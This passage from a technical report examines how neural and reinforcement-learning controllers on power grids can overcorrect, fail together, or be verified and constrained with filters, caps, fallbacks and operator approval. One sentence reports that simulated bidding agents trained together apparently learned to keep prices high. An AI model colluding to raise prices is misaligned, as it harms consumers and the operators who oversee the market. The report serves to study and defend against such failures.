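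Research on learned emergency control has so far relied mainly on simulation. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a US project, HADREC, to develop reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control. The load-shedding agent from 2022 described earlier learned in simulation. Wang instead trained a controller to keep adjusting generators' voltage targets after a disturbance, without disconnecting any customers. Its reward includes recent voltages, how fast voltage is changing, how far it is from normal, and the size of each adjustment. Wang tested the controller on a 9-bus grid and a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid, using software that simulates the moments after a fault.

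Including the rate of change is an improvement over rewards based only on the present voltage. Near Granada, the transmission voltage was still within its limits when the transformer tripped, so a rapid rise would have been the more useful warning. We don't know whether a controller like Wang's would have helped, because the Spanish cascade also involved rooftop systems and relay settings that no operator could see and that a simulator would have omitted.

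False alarms can also cause outages. A controller that reconsiders ten times a second makes about 315 million decisions a year. If it wrongly disconnects customers in one of every 100 million decisions, it causes about three unnecessary outages a year, on a grid that may need emergency shedding once in several years. Wrongly disconnecting 2 GW of load is itself a serious disturbance. Conventional relays avoid most such mistakes by waiting until a measured frequency or voltage crosses a threshold. A neural controller could wait for the same threshold and then choose only how much load to disconnect and where. It would act slightly later than an unrestricted controller, but a mistaken prediction could not cause a blackout on an otherwise healthy grid.

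## What happens when many learned controllers share a grid

A large grid can have thousands of controllers, and testing them one at a time does not show how they behave together. If several respond to the same problem at once, they can overcorrect it. They can also fail together if they share a flaw, which may exceed the loss of a single component that N-1 security covers.

### How sensible corrections add up to a bad one

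Suppose the voltage in a district is 4% above normal, and each controller there removes 30% of any deviation it measures. One controller acting alone brings the deviation down to 2.8%. If seven act at once on the same reading, each lowers the voltage by 1.2 percentage points. Together they lower it by 8.4 points, to 4.4% below normal. At the next step all seven raise it, again by too much.

If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the same deviation, they multiply it at every step by:

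1 − nk

With k = 0.3, the results are:

| Controllers | Multiplier per step | Deviation after one step | Deviation after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | +2.8% | +0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.4% | Almost zero |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.0% | Almost zero |
| 6 | −0.8 | −3.2% | +0.4% |
| 7 | −1.1 | −4.4% | +10.4% |

With five controllers, the deviation changes sign and halves at each step, while with seven it changes sign and grows by 10%. The deviation shrinks only while nk is below 2, so a district can add controllers for years without visible problems and become unstable when it adds one more. On a real grid, the swings would eventually stop growing because inverters reach their limits and relays disconnect equipment.

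Timing matters as much as the number of controllers. If the seven controllers took turns, each with a fresh reading, they would leave 0.7^7 of the deviation, or about 8%. Random delays can therefore help, provided that new measurements arrive between the actions. Controllers tend to act together when a shared signal, such as a new price or a five-minute data update, reaches them all at once.

When engineers write the control rules, they can look up each controller's k and add them together. A neural controller has no single k, because how strongly it responds depends on the state of the grid. Six identical neural controllers might each correct 10% of a small deviation and 40% of a large one. The multiplier would then be 0.4 on an ordinary day and −1.4 in an emergency, and engineers would not see the difference during months of normal operation.

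### RAND's simulation of spreading AI use

A working paper from the US research institute RAND looks at what happens as more of the companies on a grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled two types of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which manage electricity use for many customers, choose how much to consume. One function scores the whole grid:

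φ = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |consumption + losses − generation|

The last term penalises any mismatch between supply and demand, and λ is large enough that no player can ignore it. Each player's payoff includes the same penalty, which makes the model a potential game. When one player changes its action, its payoff and φ change by the same amount, so any change that benefits the player also benefits the grid.

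At each step, the simulation picks one player at random to reconsider its action, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that player off. The player chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is the payoff and T sets how strongly the player favours actions with higher payoffs. With T = 1, an action that pays 5 units less than another is about 148 times less likely to be chosen, so bad choices are rare but still happen.

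In the main experiment, "AI-enabled" players can choose any of their possible actions, while the others can choose only actions close to their current one. Suppose a generator produces 100 MW. Without AI, it might only be able to choose an output between 95 and 105 MW, whereas with AI it could choose anything from 0 to 400 MW. A rare bad choice by the generator without AI could reduce supply by only 5 MW. If the generator with AI drops to zero, players that move 5 MW at a time need 20 turns to replace the missing 100 MW.

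Tapia and colleagues varied the number of AI-enabled players of each type and ran every setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each. The best score the model seemed able to reach was close to zero.

| Setting | What happened to φ |
|---|---|
| 1 AI-enabled player of each type | Rose slowly and steadily, ending at about −15,000 on average |
| 3 of each type | Rose faster and stayed fairly stable, ending at about −16,000 on average |
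| 6, 10 or 12 of each type | Rose quickly, but a growing number of runs then drifted towards about −4.5 million |
| AI-enabled players limited to nearby actions | Settled at about −970,000 |

Runs that reached the poor outcome never recovered. That outcome is an equilibrium, or close to one, because a player acting alone could not easily improve on it. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the players without AI had acted as a buffer, because their mistakes were small enough for the next player to correct.

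In the paper's other tests, giving AI-enabled players more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a stronger preference for the best action did not cause a similar drift. The range of available actions therefore seems to be what matters, and the paper recommends restricting it, among other measures. But the restricted case scored far worse than the cases with one or three unrestricted adopters. The paper suggests that a wider but still limited range might do better, but does not test this.

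This is weak evidence about neural controllers. The model contains no neural networks, and it represents AI as a longer list of options plus occasional random mistakes. According to the paper, the researchers changed one ability at a time, so the main experiment does not show what would happen if AI both widened a company's choices and made its mistakes rarer. No line can overload or fail in the model, so a score of −4.5 million represents a very inefficient grid, not a blackout. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the 2020 model they started from. Their version had a good outcome near zero that the original study did not report, and the drift away from that outcome is their main finding. RAND released the paper without formal peer review, and the researchers call for more work before firm conclusions are drawn.

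In the model, players without AI correctly calculate the payoffs of nearby actions but cannot make larger moves. A later RAND web article instead describes operators without AI who "struggled to make sense" of unexpected moves by operators with it. Such confusion may well occur in real control rooms, but the model does not include it.

### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, many devices fail together because they share a design, a supplier, a model or an input. Suppose 20 solar farms produce 100 MW each, and each farm's controller has a 1% chance of wrongly shutting down during a nearby short circuit. If the controllers err independently, the chance of losing five or more farms at once is roughly 1 in 700,000. If all 20 run the same neural network on nearly the same readings, the chance of losing all 2,000 MW is 1%. The average loss is 20 MW either way, so average reliability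 would not distinguish the two cases.

Controllers can share a weakness in several ways. Copies of one network have the same blind spots, and a faulty update will reach all of them. Networks from different suppliers may have trained on the same simulator or public data. Even entirely different controllers will make similar mistakes if they all rely on the same wrong weather forecast.

Some of this concentration already exists. The two bidding products in the Australian study described earlier affect prices and also determine when many competing owners' batteries offer power.

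### Shared settings in California and Virginia

Power grids have already had common-mode disconnections, though none of the cases below involved AI. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on major power lines. Relays cleared one of them in about 0.04 seconds, as they should, yet 1,178 MW of solar generation stopped. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the solar farms' own inverters stopped in response to the fault, even though it had not cut off any of the farms.

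About 700 MW was lost because inverters measured the frequency incorrectly. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage waveform, and the inverters registered a frequency below 57 Hz, although the grid's frequency never fell below 59.86 Hz. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle at 60 Hz. Another 450 MW or so was lost because inverters paused when voltage dropped too low.

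NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) counts 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers in the event, so buying from many suppliers had not prevented it. The manufacturers shared a standard whose table listed an instantaneous trip at 57 Hz, and many believed it required their inverters to trip at that level. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters may trip at 57 Hz if necessary to protect equipment. The manufacturers proposed a short delay before tripping, so that the distortion could pass first. Once investigators knew what to look for, they found ten more similar losses that had occurred by May 2017.

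Data centres caused the reverse problem in Virginia, a sudden, large loss of demand. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The line's automatic controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power.

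NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of this to a counting rule. Many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of voltage disturbances, typically three within a minute, and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment. The large loss came from the combination of this rule and the grid's practice of retrying a faulted line. Both are sensible on their own, because many faults are temporary and a data centre has good reason to leave a supply that seems unreliable.

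A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a single fault in northern Virginia, correctly cleared, led data centres to drop 2,970 MW, according to PJM. Losing that load raised the voltage, which made other data centres drop a further 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of the demand on its grid at the time. Its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. In the second wave, automatic systems were reacting to one another's actions, as in the overcorrection example. Cryptocurrency mines have also cut their load during ordinary faults, according to NERC's *Incident Review* (2026).

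These events are good evidence that many separately owned devices can respond in the same way at the same time, and that their shared weakness can go unnoticed until a fault exposes it. They do not show that neural controllers are more prone to this than other devices. Neural controllers might be less prone if they learned to recognise a distorted waveform. But if they did share a flaw, it would probably be harder to find and fix than a faulty trip setting.

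### Could hijacked appliances cause a blackout?

Research on hijacked appliances gives some idea of how much simultaneous action a grid can withstand. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) considers an attacker who takes over internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them all on at once. A learned controller running a large fleet of appliances could have the same effect by mistake.

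In a small model of the western US grid, a 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a rise of only 1% started a cascade in which 263 lines failed and 86% of the load lost power. To cause that 1% rise, an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, which the study equates to 1.5% of Polish households.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations had left out much of the grid's protection. The earlier work disconnected a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rating, whereas real relays allow time that depends on the size of the overload. It also had no automatic load shedding. Huang and colleagues included both in a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses, and spread the extra demand evenly across it:

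| Sudden rise in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (823 MW) | About 820,000 | Frequency fell to 59.875 Hz; no protection had to act |
| 10% (8,227 MW) | More than 8 million | Relays shed 5% of the load, and the frequency stopped falling |
| 30% | About 24 million | Parts of the grid ran at different frequencies; heavy load shedding but no system-wide blackout |

Huang and colleagues also question the Polish result because a sudden 1% rise in demand is usually a smaller shock than the loss of the largest plant, which an N-1 secure grid can withstand. The Texas grid holds at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand was about 700 MW. They argue that if a 1% rise did bring down the Polish model, the model was probably not N-1 secure.

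This answer to the 1% scenario is convincing, but it assumes the extra demand is evenly spread. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) found in simulations of smaller test grids that attacks succeeded much more often when they concentrated on a few neighbouring places where voltage was already close to unstable. The attacker has to know where those places are. On a 39-bus grid, only five or six of the 9,139 possible groups of three buses gave a reasonable chance of success. A supplier's fleet could be concentrated in one area simply because its customers live there.

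Load shedding also helps only when demand is too high. Huang and colleagues point out that it cannot respond to a sudden drop in demand, which raises the grid's frequency and may make generators disconnect. The Virginia events were drops of this kind, and PJM's grid withstood a concentrated loss of nearly 4%.

### Training controllers together

Multi-agent training is meant to prevent overcorrection by having controllers learn in the same simulation. Suppose each controller's reward is minus the square of the deviation that remains after it acts. A controller that trains alone gets the highest reward by removing the whole deviation, so it learns k = 1. Two such controllers on one grid multiply the deviation by 1 − 2 = −1 at each step, and the voltage swings back and forth indefinitely. Seven multiply it by −6, so the swings grow.

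If all seven train together and share one reward, they get the highest reward when their corrections together remove exactly the whole deviation, for example when each removes a seventh of it. They can learn to do this without exchanging messages in service. In a common version of the method, an extra network receives every controller's readings and actions during training and scores each action, but each controller later uses only its own readings. Wang's simulations of communication failures, described earlier, gave encouraging results for this kind of division of labour.

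Training several controllers at once is harder than training one, because the effect of each controller's actions keeps changing as the others learn. A shared reward also doesn't show how much each controller contributed to the result.

The result depends on which controllers trained together. If three of the seven go out of service, the other four correct only 57% of the deviation per step, which is slower but safe. If a controller that trained alone joins the seven, the total correction rises to twice the deviation and the endless swing returns. A company can train all its own controllers together, but it usually cannot include a competitor's. Competitors could share a simulator or publish how strongly their fleets respond. This might create a different problem, since the simulated bidding agents described earlier also trained together, and some apparently learned to keep prices high.

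Tapia and colleagues suggest another form of coordination, in which a central authority moves several players at once. This might get their simulated grid out of the poor equilibrium, which no single player could do alone. Real grid operators already have some of this authority through dispatch, but they do not control every battery and car charger.

Joint training does not protect against common-mode failure and can make it more likely. Developers often give all the agents the same neural network to speed up learning, so every agent has the same blind spots. Using different networks reduces that risk, but engineers then have to retest the whole combination whenever one supplier updates its network.

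## What can be proved about a neural controller, and what limits can be enforced

A test covers only the cases that engineers run. For some neural networks, software can prove that no input in a stated range produces an output beyond a given limit. Engineers can also restrict a network they cannot fully verify with separate software or hardware that corrects, caps or replaces its actions. Most of these methods depend on accurate grid models and measurements.

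### Searching a whole region for the worst output

Formal verification treats a network's input as an unknown and searches a whole region for the worst output. Suppose a surrogate model sets a plant's output from 42 loads, each between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and the plant can produce at most 400 MW. The verification problem is:

maximise f(x) − 400, subject to 0.6 × x_max ≤ x ≤ x_max

Here x lists the loads, x_max lists their maximum values, and f(x) is the network's output. If the maximum is zero or less, the network respects the limit for every combination of loads in the region, including those nobody has tested. If it is 30, the network can exceed the limit by 30 MW, and the solver also returns the loads that cause this. Engineers can then simulate that case or add it to the training data.

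To solve this problem, the software has to describe the network in a form that an optimisation solver accepts. Most of the networks in this research use ReLU units, which pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. Write z for a unit's total, h for its output, and l and u for the lowest and highest values that z can take in the region. If l is negative and u is positive, these conditions describe the unit exactly:

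- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × b
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)
- b is either 0 or 1

The binary variable b records whether the unit is on. Suppose l is −0.5 and u is 0.5. If z is 0.3, b = 0 would require h to be both at most zero and at least 0.3, which is impossible, so b must be 1. The second and fourth conditions then make h equal to 0.3. If z is −0.2, only b = 0 works, and h is zero. Apart from b, everything is linear, so the solvers that grid companies use for yes-or-no decisions in day-ahead planning can also search a neural network.

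A unit needs a binary variable only if it is undecided, meaning on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If l is zero or more, the unit always passes on its total, and if u is zero or less, it always outputs zero. Ten undecided units have up to 1,024 on-off patterns, and 65 have up to about 4 × 10^19. Solvers can rule out large groups of patterns without examining each one, but solving time can still grow very steeply with the number of undecided units.

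### How tight the bounds are

The software has to find l and u before it can tell which units are undecided. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one layer at a time. Take a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first term lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic combines the extremes, which gives y a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. Neither extreme can occur, because x would need a different value in each term. In fact, y equals x until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, so its true range is 0 to 0.5.

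Loose bounds never hide a violation, but they can make a proof fail. If the limit on y were 0.6, interval arithmetic could not show that the network stays within it. The bounds also tend to get looser with each layer.

Linear bound propagation works better because it tracks how each unit depends on x. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. In this example, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never above the line 0.5x and never below the line x − 0.5. Subtracting these lines from x shows that y is at least 0.5x and at most 0.5, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.5. A poorer choice of lines gives a looser bound. Zero is also a valid lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5), but with it the upper bound on y would be 1.

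If the best lines are still too loose, the software can split the region at the point where a unit switches. The second unit is off for x below 0.5 and on for x above 0.5, so every unit's state is fixed within each part. Enough splitting gives an exact answer, but each split can double the amount of computation.

### Worst cases on simulated grids

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) describe their work as the first to verify neural networks for power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe but did not control the grid. For a 162-bus grid, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes on a network with four layers of 100 units. They then trained a version with 80% of the weights set to zero, and the solver finished in 22 seconds. That version still classified 99.7% of test cases correctly.

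The study also shows that a proof about a neural network's output does not guarantee that the grid is safe. On a 9-bus grid, the solver found the largest region around zero generation and load in which the reduced network classified every operating point as safe. That region was slightly larger than the truly safe one, so the network classified some unsafe points as safe even though the proof about its output was correct.

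*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to surrogates that set the output of power plants, using the simplified DC equations. Each neural network had three layers of 50 units, and each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The paper compared the worst breach of a generator limit in 100,000 sampled cases with the worst the solver found anywhere in that range of loads. The figures are averages over five trained networks.

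| Grid | Maximum total load | Worst breach in samples | Worst breach in region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 5.6 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 6.7 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 MW | 228.0 MW | 1,563.3 MW | 6.9 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 7.7 |

These networks had average errors below 1% of the generators' range. But on the 300-bus grid, verification showed that some combination of ordinary loads would make the network exceed a generator's limit by more than 3,600 MW. Testing 100,000 samples had found no violation close to that size. Verification also showed that, on the 57-bus grid, no combination of loads in the region would make the network overload a line.

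The calculations ran on a laptop. Tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst generator and line violations took another 1.4 minutes. The harder problem of finding how far the neural network's dispatch could be from the cheapest one was still unsolved after three hours on the two largest grids.

These results are weaker than the word "guarantee" implies. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the roughly 56% of units that were always on or always off in the samples. The samples do not prove that those units never switch elsewhere in the region, so the search could have missed an even worse case.

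The worst cases lay at the edges of the input region. When the researchers kept the same networks on three grids but narrowed the permitted range of each load from 60–100% to 68–92%, every worst-case figure fell to less than 20% of its original value. This suggests that engineers can reduce the worst case by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will operate in, provided that something else takes over outside the narrower range.

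Adding the grid's equations to the training can also make worst-case violations smaller than those of conventional networks, as Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) found in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) ran the search on a 1,354-bus grid, again with the DC equations, and gave the solver up to six hours for each problem.

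### Larger cases from 2025

The full alternating-current equations are harder because they multiply unknown voltages and currents. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) handled them on grids of 57 to 793 buses, using networks with three layers of up to 250 units. In each round of training, linear bound propagation gave an upper estimate of the worst violation anywhere in the region, and the training penalised that estimate. After training, a slower version with splitting calculated the final bounds.

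They compared two kinds of network. One sets the generators' power and voltage, and a conventional power-flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. The other predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all the flows.

| | Network that sets generators | Network that predicts all voltages |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a conventional optimiser | 40 to 140 times faster | 6,780 to 60,397 times faster |
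| Does supply match demand? | Yes, if the power-flow solver finds a solution | Only approximately |
| What the worst-case search covers | Generator power and voltage | All the operating limits |

The voltage network is easier to verify because every limit can be checked by applying a fixed formula to its output. The conventional solver corrects its answer repeatedly, and the bounds cannot be carried through those corrections. However, the voltage network can leave some demand unserved, and the researchers accepted a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid.

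Giraud and colleagues say they are the first to verify all operational constraints of large surrogates. They calculated a ceiling on each type of violation, which does not guarantee that the networks always stay within limits. For the networks that set generators, the new training reduced the worst violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. The worst violation of generator voltage limits fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 times normal voltage on the others. A violation of 0.1 is as large as the entire range that Grid Mind had to maintain, from 0.95 to 1.05. These ceilings are useful for comparing networks, but they would not justify letting a network run a grid unchecked.

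Much larger networks can be analysed if the goal is to find bad cases rather than prove there are none. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. Their largest had 9.64 million adjustable numbers and controlled a 118-bus grid, for which the exact calculation takes more than 15 hours. They searched for conditions in which the network's choices would cut off the most customers, even after operators had adjusted the power plants as well as possible.

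The search took between about 1 and 31 seconds. In all 12 combinations of grid and network, it found more load shedding than the worst of 100 random samples. For the largest network, it found 42% more on the 118-bus grid and 2.6 times as much on the 24-bus grid. The true worst case could be worse, because the search can stop at a local maximum and uses a relaxed version of the grid's equations. The search can therefore show that a network is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

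On the 14-bus grid, the search found a bad case in which most loads drew the maximum active power (the power that does useful work) and most drew the minimum reactive power. An engineer designing a stress test would probably have raised both, because high reactive demand usually makes load shedding more likely. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand leads the neural network to switch off more lines, leaving too little capacity for the high active demand.

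### Stability built into the controller

These searches examine one decision at a time. A controller that adjusts power every fraction of a second could stay within every limit on its output and still make the grid's frequency swing more and more widely. Cui, Jiang and Zhang restrict the shape of a neural controller so that the grid remains stable whatever weights training produces.

Each controller reads only the frequency at its own location. Let ω be the deviation from normal frequency and u(ω) the amount by which the controller reduces the power supplied there. The condition is that u is zero when ω is zero and increases with ω, so the controller must cut more supply the further the frequency rises above normal, and add more the further it falls below.

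The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the steady state, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the grid moves. A grid with a single generator shows the idea. Its frequency obeys

M × dω/dt = P − D × ω − u(ω)

where M represents inertia, P is the surplus of supply over demand before the controller acts, and D is natural damping, such as the drop in motors' consumption when they slow down. The frequency settles at ω*, where the right-hand side is zero. Take V = ½ × M × (ω − ω*)² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is:

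dV/dt = −D × (ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*))

The first term is never positive. If u increases with ω, the two brackets in the second term always have the same sign, so their product is positive and the minus sign in front of it makes V fall. If training produced a rule that responded less to a large deviation than to a small one, the second term could become positive and the frequency could move away from its steady value. For a grid with many generators, V also includes the energy associated with the angles between their rotors.

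Engineers can impose the condition by limiting how the ReLU units combine. The small network in the interval example has a slope of 1 up to 0.5 and zero after that, so it rises and then levels off, like the output of a battery that reaches its maximum power. A larger network can have many bends, as long as the slope never becomes negative. Training sets where the bends go and how steep each section is.

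The guarantee is that frequency settles after a disturbance that is not too large. It does not rule out that, before settling, frequency falls low enough for relays to disconnect customers, or that a line becomes overloaded. The grid model assumes lossless lines, constant voltages, and a controller that responds immediately.

The last assumption matters because a proof for continuous control carries over to a real device only if the device takes readings and acts fast enough. Chen and colleagues observe that frequency changes continuously, while most reinforcement learning methods work in separate time steps. The seven controllers in the earlier example of overcorrection all had increasing rules, but the voltage still swung out of control because they acted in steps on the same outdated reading.

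### Correcting an action before it reaches the grid

In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Chen, Arnold and colleagues point out, physical limits are not explicit constraints on the policy. A safety filter adds them afterwards. It takes the action a₀ that the neural controller proposes and finds the nearest action that a grid model predicts to be safe:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖², subject to g(s, a) ≤ 0

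Here s is the measured state, and g lists how far each predicted voltage and flow is above its limit. If a₀ is safe, the filter does not change it.

Suppose the voltage in a district is 4% above normal and the limit is 5%. One unit of reactive power from inverter A raises the voltage by 0.2 percentage points, and one unit from inverter B raises it by 0.1. The controller proposes 8 units from A and 6 from B, which would add 2.2 points and bring the voltage to 6.2% above normal. The filter replaces this with the nearest safe action, 3.2 units from A and 3.6 from B, which adds exactly 1 point. It reduces A's output more because each unit from A has more effect on the voltage.

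The result is safe but not good, since the voltage was already high and the inverters should have lowered it. A filter prevents breaches of the limits but does not supply the right decision. It also enforces only the limits that engineers include. In the earlier example of three lines rated at 120 MW each, a filter that checks only present flows would allow 300 MW in total. It would reduce the total to 240 MW only if it also checked the flows that would follow the loss of one line.

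Sometimes no action is safe. If the voltage is 8% above normal and the inverters together can lower it by only 2 points, the filter has no solution. Its designers must decide in advance what it does then, such as choosing the action with the smallest breach or handing over to another controller. A filter that looks only one step ahead can also cause this situation by using up reserves that the next step will need.

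*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes surrogates with a final "repair" or "completion" layer that turns the network's raw output into a dispatch that satisfies the constraints. Training runs through this layer, so the network learns to produce outputs that give a good dispatch after the correction.

Correcting a neural network's decisions takes time. In the study by Chevalier and colleagues, recalculating the plants' output after the neural network had switched lines took 0.01 to 0.06 seconds on the two smaller grids and 0.2 to 4.2 seconds on the 118-bus grid. The most thorough correction in the dispatch benchmark by Liu and colleagues took about half a second on a grid of the same size. Delays of this length don't matter for a dispatch every five minutes, but they are far too long for frequency control, where 0.5 seconds can be a large part of the time before relays disconnect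 customers.

### Caps on size and speed

A cap is a simpler limit that doesn't require predicting the grid's response. Suppose software controlling a fleet of batteries can change their combined output by at most 10 MW every five minutes and must keep it within 60 MW of schedule. If the software wrongly orders full discharge, output takes 30 minutes to rise from schedule to 60 MW above it, and stops there. The device enforcing the cap needs only the schedule and the previous command, so the cap still works if every voltage and power reading is wrong.

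The cap should sit outside the learned software, because a faulty update to the network could also remove a cap built into its last layer.

Caps slow the controller's response. If the grid suddenly needs 40 MW from this fleet, the controller takes 20 minutes to supply it, which loses most of the speed that justified automatic control. Engineers can recover some of that speed by allowing faster changes in one direction. For example, they might let batteries stop charging at once but raise the charging rate only slowly, because a sudden extra load is more dangerous on that part of the grid.

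A cap on each fleet does not limit the combined effect of many fleets. If 50 fleets run the same software and each can deviate from its schedule by 60 MW, a fault in that software could shift 3,000 MW. To protect the grid, whoever sets the caps has to base them on the total that might fail at once, and compare that total with the largest loss that operators have prepared for.

### A fallback that works when it is needed

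Stewart and colleagues say that high-consequence uses, such as autonomous protection, may need hybrid designs with a fallback and conditions for manual control. For voltage control, the fallback could be the fixed rule that many inverters already have, under which they absorb more reactive power as the local voltage rises.

Several events could trigger the change: an input outside the verified range, the loss of the signal that shows the software is still running, or several proposals in a row that the filter had to correct. The trigger should be easier to set off than to reset. Otherwise, control could pass back and forth every few seconds when the grid is near the threshold, and each change would disturb the voltage.

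The two controllers' settings will usually differ, so the change from one to the other should be gradual to avoid a sudden jump in reactive power like the one described earlier. Suppose the neural controller has set an inverter to absorb 30 units of reactive power and the fallback rule would set it to 12. If the fallback starts from 30 and moves by 0.1 units per second, the change takes three minutes, which gives operators or other equipment time to compensate.

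Engineers can test the switch to a fallback on the real grid by making it deliberately, first on a quiet day and then under heavier load. Without such tests, the fallback may sit unused for years while new lines and solar farms make its settings obsolete.

A fallback also costs money while it runs. If the neural controller in the Belgian wind-farm study handed over to the simple price threshold 5% of the time, and conditions at those times were average, the overall cost would rise by about 30%, from €0.21 to €0.27 per installed megawatt per quarter-hour. This extra cost gives companies an incentive to make the trigger less sensitive. But the comparison favours the neural controller because it covers only ordinary trading, not the cost of a rare failure.

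In some cases a fallback improves results, as the slower expert program did for the switching networks that faced unfamiliar outages.

### What proofs and filters take on trust

A proof holds only for the grid described in it. Venzke and colleagues assume that the connections between buses stay the same, so their result for line flows no longer applies once a line goes out of service. Engineers could repeat the search for each possible outage. At 1.4 minutes per search, checking the loss of each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus grid would take a little over four hours, so it could run overnight. Checking all 17,205 pairs of lines would take nearly 17 days, and engineers would have to start again whenever they retrained the neural network.

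A filter also relies on its model, so an error in the model can let an unsafe action through. In the two-inverter example, if the inverters affect the voltage 50% more than the model assumes, the corrected action adds 1.5 points instead of 1 and the voltage reaches 5.5%, above the limit. Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the filter's limit lower, but the filter will then reject some safe actions.

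False measurements are worse because they can make the filter useless without any sign of trouble. Suppose the actual voltage is 4% above normal, but a faulty or falsified reading puts it at 2%. The filter calculates that the controller's original proposal would bring the voltage to 4.2%, finds no breach, and passes the action unchanged. The actual voltage rises to 6.2%. The proof for the neural network fails in a similar way, since it guarantees only that a given input will not lead to a bad output, and the input no longer describes the grid.

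Independent sensors are the most direct defense against false readings. If the filter has its own voltage meter and a separate communication link, a false reading goes unnoticed only if it appears on both meters. If two meters show 2% and 4%, the filter can use the more dangerous value, although a broken meter would then block useful actions. If three meters show 2.0%, 3.9% and 4.0%, it can use the middle value, and one false reading makes almost no difference. Extra meters cost money, and they add little security if they all send their readings through the same computer.

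Physical protection goes further because it doesn't depend on the controller's estimate of the grid's state. A relay that measures the current in a line will disconnect the line when the current is too high, whatever the neural network, the filter or the state estimator has calculated. This makes it much harder for a bad command to destroy equipment, but the command can still cause a blackout, because many cascades spread when relays disconnect overloaded lines.

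Separate devices can also make the same error. In the Californian wildfire event of 2016, inverters did so even though they took their own measurements. Backup sensors and relays therefore protect best when they measure something different from the controller's inputs, for instance current as well as voltage, and have a different design.

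## Human approval, operating rules and legal responsibility

Proofs and filters depend on an accurate picture of the grid, so many companies also want a person to approve what a learned system proposes. ERCOT, for example, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives operators recommendations. A November 2024 NERC white paper likewise says that operators should make the final decision. Approval can prevent a bad action only if the operator has time to examine it and can recognise that it is bad.

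### Where there is time to approve an action

The seconds to minutes that an operator needs to decide are available for some tasks but not for others.

| Task | Time available | What an operator can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tomorrow's plants | Hours | Compare alternatives and ask for new studies |
| Dispatch every five minutes | A few minutes | Approve or reject the proposal |
| Relieving an overloaded line by switching | Minutes | Approve one of a few options |
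| Stopping a voltage collapse | Tens of seconds to minutes | Stop an automatic action, if already watching |
| Stopping a fall in frequency | About two seconds in the earlier US example | Set limits beforehand and review the action afterwards |

For the fastest actions, the operator's real decision comes earlier, in choosing when to enable the controller and how much equipment it may move.

A veto rule is a compromise for actions that can wait about a minute. The software announces an action and carries it out after 60 seconds unless the operator stops it. If the operator is too busy to respond, the action goes ahead, which is dangerous if the controller is wrong. Requiring approval instead would mean that nothing happens until the operator responds, which is dangerous if a line is overheating. Designers therefore have to decide, for each type of action, whether a wrong action or a missed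 one would do more harm.

### Why a person may approve a bad action

A controller that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. An operator who spent two minutes on each would need 4.8 hours of that shift. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the control room receives about 105 wrong recommendations a year, but each operator sees one only about every seven shifts. The other thousand or so recommendations in those shifts are good, and each gives the operator a little more reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

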